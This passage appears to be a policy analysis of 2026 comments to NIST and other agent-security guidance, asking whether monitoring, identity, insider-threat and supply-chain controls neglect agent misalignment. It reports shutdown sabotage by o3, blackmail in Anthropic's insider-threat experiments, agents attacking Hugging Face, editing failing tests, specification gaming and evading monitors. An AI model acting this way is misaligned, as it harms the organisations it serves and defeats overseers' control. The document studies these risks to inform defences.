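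Records also help investigators find the cause after an alarm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides causes into system-related factors such as dangerous training data, contextual ones such as prompt injection, and cognitive ones such as misunderstanding a request. The paper recommends collecting activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools so that investigators can tell these causes apart. A public report of a deleted database would rarely include the agent's written reasoning, which might show whether the agent was following an injected instruction or had misunderstood its user.

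Even a prompt alarm may come too late. The coding agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds, which would have left an analyst very little time to read an alert. In the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) pointed out that rolling back the agent's own system does not recall sent messages or reverse settled payments. He thought it more practical to have people approve irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

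### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Monitoring rare events is difficult even with a good detector. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged session is harmful is:

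P(harmful | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need more than a hundred analysts working eight hours a day, and nearly all of them would finish the day without finding a real one. Partnership on AI warned that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who operate it.

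Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The detector catches every harmful session | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| 1,000 sessions a day are harmful instead of 10 | 990 | 9,990 | 1 in 11 |

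Reducing false alarms helps the analysts far more than catching the last few harmful sessions. Mallah wanted monitoring systems to be able to shut down higher-risk agents without waiting for a person, because agents act faster than people can respond. With the original detector, automatic shutdowns would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions a day. A bank might accept that for large transfers, but few companies would accept it for every email an agent drafts.

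The last row of the table is relevant to misalignment. Attacks are rare, so if a company also counts harm from uncompromised agents, more of its alarms will be real, perhaps many more. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes failure as "a normal and ordinary part of agentic systems", because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and a plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. Companies therefore have a practical reason to monitor both kinds of harm together, apart from any concern about loss of control.

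But false alarms could also push companies the other way. A team that gets 10,000 alarms a day may turn off the anomaly detector and keep only the signatures, most of which describe attacks. Unfamiliar forms of misalignment would then get less attention, without anyone deciding to ignore them. This is plausible, but nothing in the comments shows that it has happened.

### Misbehaviour that looks normal

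Anomaly detection can cover unusual harmful behaviour whatever its cause, but it works badly for misalignment that looks normal.

Some tendencies do not show until circumstances change. A detector watching the agent that learned to go to a coin's usual location would have found nothing abnormal until the researchers moved the coin. That delay does little harm in a game, but it could be serious if the first unusual situation is an emergency at a power company.

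The baseline may also include bad behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has edited the tests its code fails ever since it was deployed. The detector learns that editing tests is normal, and might raise an alarm when the agent fixes the code instead. Data & Society notes that agents may "cut corners to ensure task success" while appearing to succeed, so a company could easily include such behaviour in its baseline without realising. Human employees have bad habits too, but thousands of copies of one model may all have the same habit, leaving the company no copies without it for comparison.

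Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. In Anthropic's salary case, for example, reading any one budget or job offer letter is ordinary for the agent. Security analysts know this problem from human attackers, who, as Elastic puts it, often take "many small actions that look harmless individually". Analysts deal with it by connecting the actions, but they need some idea of what the actions might add up to, which is harder to guess for a misaligned agent than for a thief.

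The Foundation for American Innovation suggested two remedies. One is to measure "intent deviation", or how far an agent has drifted from its authorised purpose during a job. The other is a risk budget, which limits the total risk an agent may take on during a long task. An operator could, for example, give an agent 100 points, deduct 1 for each ordinary document and 20 for each one with personal data, and require a person's approval once the points run out. The salary agent would have to stop for approval after five offer letters. An operator can use a risk budget without working out the agent's goals, although someone still has to decide which documents are sensitive. Mallah similarly wanted companies to treat it as a warning sign when an agent gradually accumulates credentials and knowledge, even if no single action has triggered an alert.

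When several agents share the work, the steps may be spread across all of them. Mallah cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents interacted in ways none of their designers intended. He argued that companies have to monitor the whole group, because each agent's record can look normal. He acknowledged that nobody has a validated method for detecting such coordination.

### Testing before release

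One reply to these criticisms is that monitoring was never supposed to do everything, and that developers can look for bad tendencies before they release a model. In a propensity test, developers can create an unusual situation instead of waiting for one, for example by moving the coin or giving a coding agent a test that it can pass only by cheating. They also judge the model against a standard they have chosen, so a habit like editing tests counts as a failure even if it is common.

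How well this works depends on how often the model misbehaves. Mallah cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 runs. Almost any test of that situation would reveal the problem. But suppose a model causes harm in ten of every million ordinary sessions, as in the example above. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* test sessions is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, so developers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing any. Testing situations likely to prompt misbehaviour can improve their chances, but the results would not show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Monitoring has an advantage for rare misbehaviour because a million real sessions a day would include about ten harmful ones.

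The two methods therefore complement each other, and at least one submission asked for both. Mallah recommended that testers observe an agent over long periods before release, while it does realistic work with legitimate access. They would look for signs that it was collecting more data than its tasks required, shaping what its overseers saw, or trying to leave something running after a shutdown. He argued that standard security tests would miss these behaviours because an agent can do all of them without taking an unauthorised action. After release, he wanted anomaly detection for each agent and for the system as a whole. He regards detecting whether a model behaves differently under evaluation as an open problem, and similar doubts apply to monitoring.

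The Foundation for American Innovation also made separate proposals for before and after deployment, but the first concerned which customers should have access to powerful cyber capabilities. The researchers at Princeton University came closer to addressing misalignment by proposing reliability tests before use and failure reports afterwards, but a reliable agent can still be misaligned.

Respondents could propose propensity tests under Question 3(a), which asked for ways to identify threats and risks "during AI agent systems development". But the Future of Life Institute already worked on large-scale risks from advanced AI, so it probably needed less prompting to suggest such tests than a company that sells monitoring software.

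## Endpoint protection and insider threat: agents with valid permissions

Tests and monitoring help a company detect when an agent misbehaves. The company can also limit the damage the agent does, using methods that security engineers developed for laptops, employees and ordinary software. Many commenters on CAISI's 2026 request recommended these methods. Most treated the agent as another part of the network to secure, but a few treated the agent itself as a possible threat.

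### Endpoints, identities and sandboxes

An *endpoint* is a device that connects to a network, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. Early antivirus software compared the files on each device with a list of known malicious ones. Newer tools, called *endpoint detection and response* (EDR), also record which programs run on the device, which files they open and which addresses they contact. If an accountant opens an email attachment that starts a command line to download a program from an unfamiliar address, an EDR tool can stop the download, disconnect the laptop from the network and show an analyst how the incident began.

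Companies combine this with controls on users. An identity system checks who is asking for access (*authentication*) and then what that person may do (*authorisation*). Under least privilege, an accountant can open the ledger but not the personnel files, so a thief who steals her password can't open those files either.

*Isolation* means running a program in a closed-off environment, or sandbox, so that it can't access anything outside. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told NIST that agents should run in virtual machines rather than containers, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Containers on the same computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to reach everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent would also have to break the software that keeps the virtual machines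 apart. This extra barrier helps whether a hacker or the agent itself is trying to get out.

### The agent as a non-human identity

To apply these methods to AI agents, commenters had to decide how to classify them. The security company CrowdStrike, in its *Request for Information Response* (2026), recommended EDR for AI systems, but also recommended that companies manage agents as "non-human identities", a term security engineers already used for accounts that belong to software, such as a program that backs up a database every night. Okta, which sells login software, wanted agents to be "first-class digital identities". According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, described agents as "actors embedded within a broader enterprise ecosystem". The Coalition argued that managing an agent's risks requires knowing its permissions,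 connections and possible routes through a network.

The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) gives the clearest reasons for assigning agents their own identities. The foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, considered the most pressing threat to be people lending agents their passwords and access keys. Its members reported that private equity firms had AI assistants reading merger documents while logged in as partners, and that insurers had agents deciding claims while logged in as adjusters. If an insurer's agent approves a fraudulent claim, the records attribute the approval to the adjuster.

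The foundation mainly recommended that every agent have its own credentials, verifiably linked to the person or organisation it acts for. A company could then give an agent narrower permissions than its user has, which Amazon had apparently not done with Kiro. The foundation also wanted access tokens, which are temporary digital passes, to expire within minutes. Its members had seen companies store four-month tokens for agents.

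Most of the filing is about credentials, but one paragraph covers "behavioral unpredictability without compromise". The foundation warned that an agent may pursue "objectives misaligned with user intent" even if nobody manipulates it, and mentioned research on models that deceive their users or overseers. The foundation, which writes login standards, thus reached the second of the four levels of attention by naming misalignment and describing it without an attacker. But for controls on the model itself, it deferred to NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which excludes failures that happen without an adversary.

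CrowdStrike's March filing did not mention misalignment. It listed "detecting anomalous behavior" among the best practices for agents, without defining the phrase. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2026), sent to NIST on 2 April in reply to a separate paper on agent identity, gave almost the same list but specified that anomalous behaviour includes "behavior that strays from the intent of the human involved". CrowdStrike did not explain how a tool would work out what the human intended. The addition may have been routine editing, or a response to a question in the identity paper about how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. If it was a response, a narrow question about identity brought a security vendor closer to misalignment than CAISI's general question about threats had.

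### Limiting harm without knowing the cause

The best argument for all these controls is that they limit harm whatever its cause, as checking an accounting agent's payments against a list of suppliers does. Suppose that on one day in a thousand, a company's payments agent sends all the money it can to the wrong account. Attackers cause 50% of these failures, ordinary errors cause 40% and misalignment causes 10%. If the agent can pay out $1 million a day, the expected loss is $1,000 a day. A filter that blocks 90% of attacks reduces this to $550. A daily payment limit of $10,000 reduces it to $10, and the company can set the limit without knowing how often each cause occurs.

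Officials can also adopt such a limit without agreeing on how serious misalignment is. Those who consider it speculative could sign the same guidance as those who consider it the main danger, telling companies to restrict what agents can access.

Mallah, in the Future of Life Institute's submission, argued that companies should rely first on fixed controls outside the model, because such a control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". An AI system supervising another may fall for the same deceptions as a human supervisor. He cited research by the institute's president and a group at MIT, which found that such supervision breaks down predictably when the supervised model is more capable than its supervisor. He therefore wanted permissions that someone has to grant explicitly, that expire by default and that an agent can't pass on. He also wanted a cap on how many new agents an agent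 can start. Without one, a payments agent with a $10,000 limit could start 49 copies of itself, and the 50 agents could together pay out $500,000.

Mallah thought least privilege carries over well from NIST's existing frameworks, and he proposed a bill of materials for agents. But he thought the frameworks failed to settle which instructions an agent should follow when those from its user, its developer and the platform it runs on conflict. For example, an identity system's record that an agent acts for a particular employee doesn't determine what the agent should do if that employee asks for something the developer has forbidden.

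### NIST's work on agent identity

A month after CAISI published its questions, another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), took up identity separately. The NCCoE builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed that the NCCoE demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. They limited the first project to agents inside an organisation, whose actions are easier to see and control, and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources.

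The paper does not mention misalignment, while prompt injection has its own group of questions. Two other questions come close to misalignment. In one, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A manager can list the systems a payroll clerk needs, but an agent told to sort out late invoices might need the email archive, the contracts folder, the bank's website or none of them. Giving the agent access to everything it might need largely defeats the purpose of least privilege, but if it gets only what it will certainly need, it may have to stop halfway.

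CrowdStrike pointed out in its reply that the paper mostly assumed one person working with one agent. The company asked NIST to consider other arrangements, including agents that receive a general charter, assign themselves work and run indefinitely. Least privilege is hardest to apply to these agents because they choose their own tasks.

The other question was how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is allowed to see the result. This is very similar to the salary case that Anthropic described to CAISI a month later. Specialists in access control had identified the same problem without discussing misaligned goals, which is some evidence that their vocabulary can be extended to risks from AI agents.

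The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, two of the paper's authors discussed themes from the responses in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. Much of the post covers familiar problems such as shared passwords, but it also warns against relying too heavily on human approval. Attackers sometimes send a user repeated login requests until the user accepts one just to make them stop, and a user whose agent keeps asking for permission can develop the same habit.

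The post goes further than the February paper in describing what agents tend to do. Agents with broad access may delete whole datasets in pursuit of a goal. Even when permissions are narrow, according to the post, "an agent's opportunistic nature can drive it to exploit vulnerabilities" or to find forgotten credentials that give it more access. This describes a propensity and does not involve an attacker. It appeared in a post about identity management, so it looks like a case of expression.

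But recent events may explain it better than the vocabulary does. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so an official writing about permissions in August would have had good reason to mention agents that get around them. The authors' remedies also all concerned access: narrower permissions, better credential management, and sandboxes for agents that run on a user's own computer. They did not suggest testing how opportunistic an agent is before deciding what access to give it.

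NIST is still working on this. In October it continued the series with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" instead of "AI" in its title. The page announces a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis, so it is not too late to propose adding propensity.

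### What permissions leave out

A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". In *Agent Security RFI*, the Center for a New American Security similarly argued that organisations using agents have to extend their trust "beyond a system's execution to its judgment". For example, a claims agent might reject valid claims because this is the quickest way to clear its queue. An identity system wouldn't detect this, because it can establish only that the agent is genuine and authorised to reject claims.

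Commenters sometimes presented this shift away from the model as progress. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary of its filing, Boston Consulting Group argued that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system is permitted to execute. This is a sensible way for engineers to divide the work, but guidance that covers only what a system is permitted to execute doesn't require anyone to find out why an agent keeps trying to do things it shouldn't.

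The reason matters because misalignment can persist. The $10 figure for the payments agent assumed that failures were rare. If the agent has learned a bad way to do its job, it may lose $10,000 every working day, or $2.5 million over a year of 250 working days. The company could correct or replace the agent if it investigated the first loss, but it might write off the first few losses as small because it trusted its limit.

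Limits on an agent's reach also weaken as the agent becomes more useful. If the company raises the payment limit to $500,000 because the agent has worked well, the expected loss goes back up to $500 a day, only slightly less than with the attack filter. The OpenID Foundation warned that privileges can accumulate across agents, so an agent that can impersonate two others, one with access to email and one with access to finance, effectively has access to both. An agent with five tools has 10 pairs of tools to check for dangerous combinations, while an agent with twenty has 190. An agent may also be able to ask for more access. NIST noted that agents could request a user's password the same way they usually request further instructions.

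Guidance on identity can leave out propensity if another document covers it. If none does, operators may follow all the guidance they have and never test for propensity.

A proposal from The Box Commons would have connected the two. Its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argued that an agent's identity is incomplete without a verified record of its behavioural safety, and that agents should need a certificate before they act in sensitive contexts. An operator would then have to find out what an agent tends to do before deciding what it may access. An agent that recognised the test could earn a certificate it didn't deserve. The proposal still seems a better answer to the objection than narrower permissions alone, because it would give companies a reason to run propensity tests.

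### Who sells the controls

Several commenters recommended something close to their own products or standards:

| Commenter | What it recommended | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | EDR and "AI detection and response" | Both |
| Okta | Verifiable identities for agents | Identity software |
| GoDaddy | A naming service for agents, tied to internet domains | Domain names |
| OpenID Foundation | A framework for deciding which credentials to trust, with its own OpenID Federation as an example | Open identity standards |
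| Cognition | Virtual machines instead of containers | Coding agents |

On 9 March, CrowdStrike told NIST that organisations without an AI detection and response tool "could lack crucial visibility" into their agents. Two weeks later, the company expanded its platform to cover AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a strategy built around the endpoint, because an agent's actions often end up running on a device. In September, CrowdStrike launched Falcon Guardian. BizTech (2026) quoted its chief executive, George Kurtz: "AI hasn't changed the attack, it has changed its speed." Taken literally, this excludes an agent that causes harm without an attack. The product might still stop such an agent, since Kurtz also promised to stop threats where agents execute.

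Wallsten and Oh Lam say the market is too fragmented for one company to capture the standard, because it has many layers, including model developers, identity vendors, cloud platforms, and makers of monitoring tools and sandboxes. Only one filer, the App Association, directly raised the effect on competition, warning that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers.

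This addresses the worry about a single dominant firm, but many firms could still share a bias. Identity vendors and sandbox makers disagree about which limit on an agent matters most, yet they all benefit if NIST treats the problem as one of limiting agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam's list of layers omits companies that test what models tend to do. A fragmented market could therefore produce guidance with many competing ways to restrict an agent but very little on why it misbehaves.

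The recommendations may still be right. CrowdStrike also investigates intrusions, and it told NIST that 35% of cloud incidents came from the abuse of valid accounts. Attackers often log in with a real user's credentials, so security teams already had a reason to monitor users with valid permissions.

### From "new insiders" to the "synthetic insider threat"

An *insider threat* is harm by someone with legitimate access, such as an engineer who sells designs to a competitor. Because the concept doesn't require an outside attacker, and CISA's definition includes harm that insiders cause unintentionally, it can be extended to misaligned agents more easily than "intrusion" can. In its comment to NIST, Ericsson called agents "new insiders", as Wallsten and Oh Lam report. It connected the concept with zero trust, which means checking requests from inside a network too. The Five Eyes security agencies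 also use the word "insider" in their guide to agents.

Mallah developed the idea furthest, under the name "synthetic insider threat". He described an agent that has legitimate access and pursues misaligned objectives from inside the organisation. Ordinary defences are unlikely to detect it because they are built to keep intruders out. The agent can gather data, credentials and influence in small steps, each of which the rules allow. Colleagues may notice when a human employee becomes bitter or secretive, but an agent gives them no such signs.

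Mallah put the most weight on a further argument about capability. A company wants an agent that understands how the organisation works. To get an invoice paid, for example, the agent may need to know who approves payments, when they do it and which payments they tend to question. An agent that knows this also knows how to get a bad payment approved. Mallah concluded that any agent able to navigate an organisation can also navigate its oversight, because both take the same ability.

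This seems mostly right, although a company can weaken the connection. An agent that pays invoices needs to know about the approval process, but not which payments auditors will sample next month. The argument also concerns an agent's ability to evade oversight. For evidence of its propensity to do so, Mallah relied on experiments such as those in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged shutdown mechanisms. He recommended that testers check whether the most capable agents can work out how an organisation monitors them, and whether they behave differently when unmonitored.

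The comparison had become well known the year before, after Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* in June 2025. Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers by placing them in fictional companies, where they had harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from company emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

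The researchers had also built the insider analogy into their experiment. They varied whether a model faced replacement and whether its goals conflicted with the company's, both of which might turn a human employee against an employer. The study is therefore good evidence that models of that period could behave like disgruntled employees in a scenario designed to elicit that behavior. It provides less evidence about failures with no human counterpart, such as the agent that went to the coin's old location because it had learned the wrong goal.

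Mallah did not cite the study in his passage on synthetic insiders, so its influence on him is a guess. By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond AI safety organisations. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, written for security managers, Schuett (2026) applied it to the Hugging Face break-in and warned that agents can hold legitimate credentials and improvise. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

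Nadella's version is narrower than Mallah's. It covers an insider who makes a mistake and one who is compromised and working for someone else. Mallah was most concerned about a third case, an agent that understands its task and is under no one's influence but competently pursues the wrong goal. A stop button would help in all three cases, but the word "insider" doesn't guarantee that people will think about the third.

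### How far the insider analogy goes

To prevent insider threats, companies rely heavily on knowledge of human motives, looking for employees with large debts, grievances or sudden unexplained wealth. An agent has no debts, and a bad tendency from its training can appear without any provocation at work. Deterrence is also less effective on agents. The risk of losing a career or going to prison may deter an employee from stealing data, but an agent has no career or legal liability, so any penalty falls on its operator or developer.

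In other ways, the insider analogy is more useful than the endpoint framing. Employers vet people before giving them sensitive access, and the equivalent for an agent is a propensity test. Companies can vet an agent more thoroughly than a person, since they can put it through the same situation a thousand times and record everything it does. Banks require two people to approve large transfers because either might be dishonest, and the same rule works for agents, provided the second approver isn't a copy of the first. People who think of agents as insider threats therefore have an established reason to ask how an agent tends to behave, whereas the endpoint framing mainly gives them reasons to ask what it can access.

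The analogy fits worst when the harm extends beyond one organisation. An insider-threat programme protects the employer, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were insiders at OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face could not have vetted these agents or narrowed the permissions OpenAI gave them, so it could only defend itself as it would against any other intruder.

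Thousands of companies may also use agents built on the same model. If that model has a bad tendency, each company sees only its own share of the harm. Mallah warned that the combined risk from failures that happen together could be orders of magnitude larger than the risk from a single agent. No company's insider-threat team is responsible for that combined risk, and a regulator that treated the problem as an insider threat might leave each company to deal with it alone.

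Mallah described another way an organisation can lose control, with no suspect involved. As it hands important work to agents, its staff gradually lose the skills to notice failures, overrule decisions or do the work by hand. He argued that this has already happened in industrial automation. The organisation may still have the authority to shut its agents down, but it can no longer function without them. Nadella's authorised person could stop an agent mid-task and have nobody left who knows how to finish the job.

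## Supply-chain security: tracing components

An organisation that can't work without its agents also depends on whoever built them. An agent usually combines a model from one company, training data from many sources and tools from developers the organisation may not know. *Supply-chain security* means checking where these components come from and whether anyone has tampered with them.

The standard example is the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, inserted malicious code into an Orion update. SolarWinds unknowingly signed the update as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed it, including federal agencies. These customers were following the normal security advice to install signed updates promptly.

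In May 2021 President Biden signed an order on cybersecurity that promoted the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a list of a program's components with their suppliers and versions. According to Morgan Lewis' legal briefing *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the order led a Commerce Department agency to publish the minimum contents of an SBOM that July. If researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that component.

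An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious code was inside Orion itself. A customer's SBOM would have shown Orion as a genuine product from its usual supplier. It would have been useful afterwards, when customers had to work out which of their systems ran the affected version.

### From software to models

By 2023 CISA had concluded that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of security agencies from the G7 countries working with the European Commission, published voluntary guidance that recommends recording 50 fields in seven groups. The fields for a model include its producer, version, training methods and any earlier model it is based on. Those for a dataset include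 its source and sensitivity.

The guidance also recommends a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If someone changes even one of a model's weights, the hash no longer matches. A buyer can therefore confirm that the model is the one its developer released, but the hash doesn't show how the model behaves.

Most of the 50 fields record identity, origin or technical details. A developer could report a bad tendency under a model's "known limitations", or through the link to its system card, a document in which developers describe a model and its test results. Another field covers security metrics, but its example is resistance to manipulation by third parties.

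The working group considered adding a field for how autonomously a system acts. It thought this could help people judge the impact of a "potentially damaging compromise", but left it out, noting that some jurisdictions might address autonomy through safety requirements. The division between security and safety helped to keep a relevant fact about agents off the list. However, the field would not have shown how an agent tends to behave, since a highly autonomous agent may behave well.

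The tools that AI agents use are also part of the supply chain. In their comment to NIST for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind and colleagues cited a security firm's analysis of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-on "skills" for agents. The firm found that 824 of about 10,700 skills were malicious. A company with a list of its agents' skills could check them against the firm's findings in minutes.

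### A bill of materials for a procurement agent

Suppose a city council buys an agent to order its office furniture, and the vendor supplies this short bill of materials:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Purchasing agent, version 2.1 |
| Model | Open-weight language model, which the vendor fine-tuned |
| Model hash | Matches the file the council received |
| Training method | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for savings |
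| Training data | 40,000 past orders from three customers |
| Tools | Supplier search, order form, payment service |
| Security controls | Prompt-injection filter, access limits |
| Security metrics | Resisted 97% of attempts at manipulation |
| Known limitations | Sometimes misreads handwritten invoices |

During training, the vendor measured savings as a percentage of the list price:

saving = (list price − price paid) / list price

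The agent finds two equally good chairs. One has a list price of £400 and sells for £200, a saving of 50%. The other has a list price of £160 and sells for £150, a saving of about 6%. The agent buys the first and reports an excellent result. This is specification gaming, although every entry in the table is true. On an order of 300 chairs, the council pays £15,000 more than it needed to.

Only the training-method line gives a hint. A careful buyer might ask how the vendor measured savings, but the G7 guidance calls for the type of training, not the details of the reward. A warning would belong under "Known limitations". To write one, the vendor would have to look for the problem, perhaps by running 500 simulated purchases in which the more expensive item had the bigger discount. If the agent chose the more expensive item in 310 of them, the entry could read, "Prefers large discounts to low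 prices (62% of 500 trials)." The council would then know to have someone compare the final prices.

A bill of materials would be a good place for that result because the hash ties it to one version of the model. If the vendor retrains the model, the hash changes, and the council knows the 62% may be out of date. This works less well when a vendor runs the model on its own servers, because the buyer never receives a file to check. The result also has to come from testing the whole agent, since different instructions or tools could change what the same model does.

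### The British code and the European standard

British officials published a draft code, an account of the comments and a final text, so readers can see what changed. The draft appeared in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One of its twelve principles was to secure the supply chain. The department limited the work to security risks *to* AI and excluded "wider issues" such as safety.

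DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 83% of the 106 people and organisations who answered the question on the supply-chain principle supported it. This was the lowest figure for any principle, although the highest was only 90%. The consultation received 123 responses in total, 68% of them from organisations, and 44% of the individuals who replied were cybersecurity or IT professionals. Each response counts equally in the percentages, whether it came from a trade body or one person. techUK (2024), which represents technology companies, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code.

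DSIT also asked whether the draft left anything out. Of the 100 respondents who answered, half said yes, and much of the detail they gave concerned ethics, bias or safety. DSIT ruled these subjects out of scope and listed the parts of government that dealt with them. One was the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, which was studying whether systems could "act autonomously and evade human oversight".

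So officials knew what they were excluding and could name the team responsible for it. This is evidence against crowding out across the government as a whole. But the institute mainly tested models and did research, while the code set out what companies should do. A company that followed the code closely would have received no comparable instructions about misalignment.

The change to the testing principle looks more like crowding out. The 2024 draft required developers to "validate that AI models perform as intended through testing". A misaligned system does not perform as intended, so this sentence arguably took misalignment to the third level of attention without naming it. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) omits the sentence. It requires developers to test their models "as part of a security assessment process" and deploying organisations to test them again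 before use. The draft would have required the purchasing agent's vendor to check that the agent saved money, but under the final code the vendor could probably comply by testing only for attacks.

DSIT explained that some respondents had found the testing provisions too prescriptive, and that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). Neither reason has much to do with whether a model performs as intended. When officials shortened the principle, they kept the parts about security, as we would expect in a security code. This is some of the better evidence for crowding out, but it is limited because the officials who drafted the sentence may have been thinking of ordinary accuracy. Officials also replaced the word "safety" with "security" in another provision, but that edit is easy to over-interpret because the original phrase was about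 the safety of data.

After comments on the supply-chain principle, DSIT added a requirement to "re-run evaluations on released models" before using them and expanded its advice on analysing logs. The resulting wording appears in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed from the British code. Under the standard, operators should look for "unexpected behaviour", which may result from data poisoning, which needs an attacker, or from data drift, in which real-world data gradually stops resembling the training data.

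ETSI adopted the standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards. The standard does not mention misalignment, so misalignment does not explicitly reach any of the four levels, although the definition of guardrails includes "alignment with ethical or operational guidelines". Several of the standard's controls, including restricted permissions and human oversight, would still limit the damage from a misaligned agent.

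Sotiropoulos, a security architect, came slightly closer in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned to accompany the code. The guide lists "excessive agency" among common threats and defines it as a system's capability to act beyond its intended scope. This definition doesn't require an attacker, but it describes what a system can do, so a company could remove an agent's excess permissions without checking how the agent uses the rest.

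### Sending test results down the supply chain

The European standard already has most of what a developer would need to warn a buyer about a bad tendency. ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with the organisations that deploy their systems, and that they document "potential failure modes", which those organisations must then tell users about. A vendor that knew about the furniture agent's preference for discounts could disclose it this way, but nobody has to test for it.

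In its 2026 request on agents, NIST asked what documentation from upstream developers would help companies that build on their models manage security threats and risks. The request's background section counted uncompromised models with misaligned objectives as a security risk, so propensity test results would have been a reasonable answer.

Siskind and colleagues asked for the strongest documentation rule, under which the Commerce Department would have federal agencies require an AI bill of materials from every AI vendor as a condition of purchase. The bill would cover the origin of the data, the model's lineage and any third parties that helped integrate the system. Their example was a model trained on data that Chinese censorship had shaped. Here the buyer is worried that the model will tend to give slanted answers, and uses the data's origin as a clue. Origin is a much weaker clue to specification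 gaming, because a developer anywhere can choose a bad reward. Even for slanted answers, asking the model some questions would be more reliable.

The same comment mentions "goal overreach" once, alongside deliberate attacks and misconfiguration. Siskind and colleagues thought one method from Idaho National Laboratory could address all three. Engineers list the outcomes that must never happen, trace how each could happen, and redesign the system to remove those paths. For the council, one such outcome might be an agent spending the annual budget in a day, which a fixed monthly limit would prevent. This is a modest case of expression, since a comment mainly about Russia, China and Iran included a control for agents that overreach on their own.

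However, the comment also claims, without giving figures, that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do. The furniture agent is a counterexample, because the council wanted it to have the authority to buy chairs and the problem was how it chose them. The tests that Siskind and colleagues proposed were also mainly for attacks, such as prompt injection and tampering with an agent's memory.

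The audience-measurement company Nielsen proposed "Data Nutrition Labels" and records of where data comes from, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam's roundup for the Technology Policy Institute. People often compare a bill of materials to the ingredients list on a food packet, but a nutrition label reports measurements of the finished food. Nielsen's labels would describe data, but a similar label for a model could report how often the model games its objectives.

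None of these commenters clearly proposed putting propensity test results in a bill of materials. The Box Commons came closest when it asked for a verified record of behavioural safety as part of an agent's identity. Mallah wanted both propensity tests and a bill of materials for agents, and the bill could easily include the test results. Another of the hundreds of commenters may well have suggested it.

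One obstacle is that vendors may not want to share the information. The Commerce Department first planned to make companies submit bills of materials every year under its connected-car rule. According to Morgan Lewis, the department dropped this requirement after comments that the information was sensitive, and instead had companies keep supporting documents to provide on request. A vendor would probably guard evidence that its agent wastes money even more closely than a list of software libraries.

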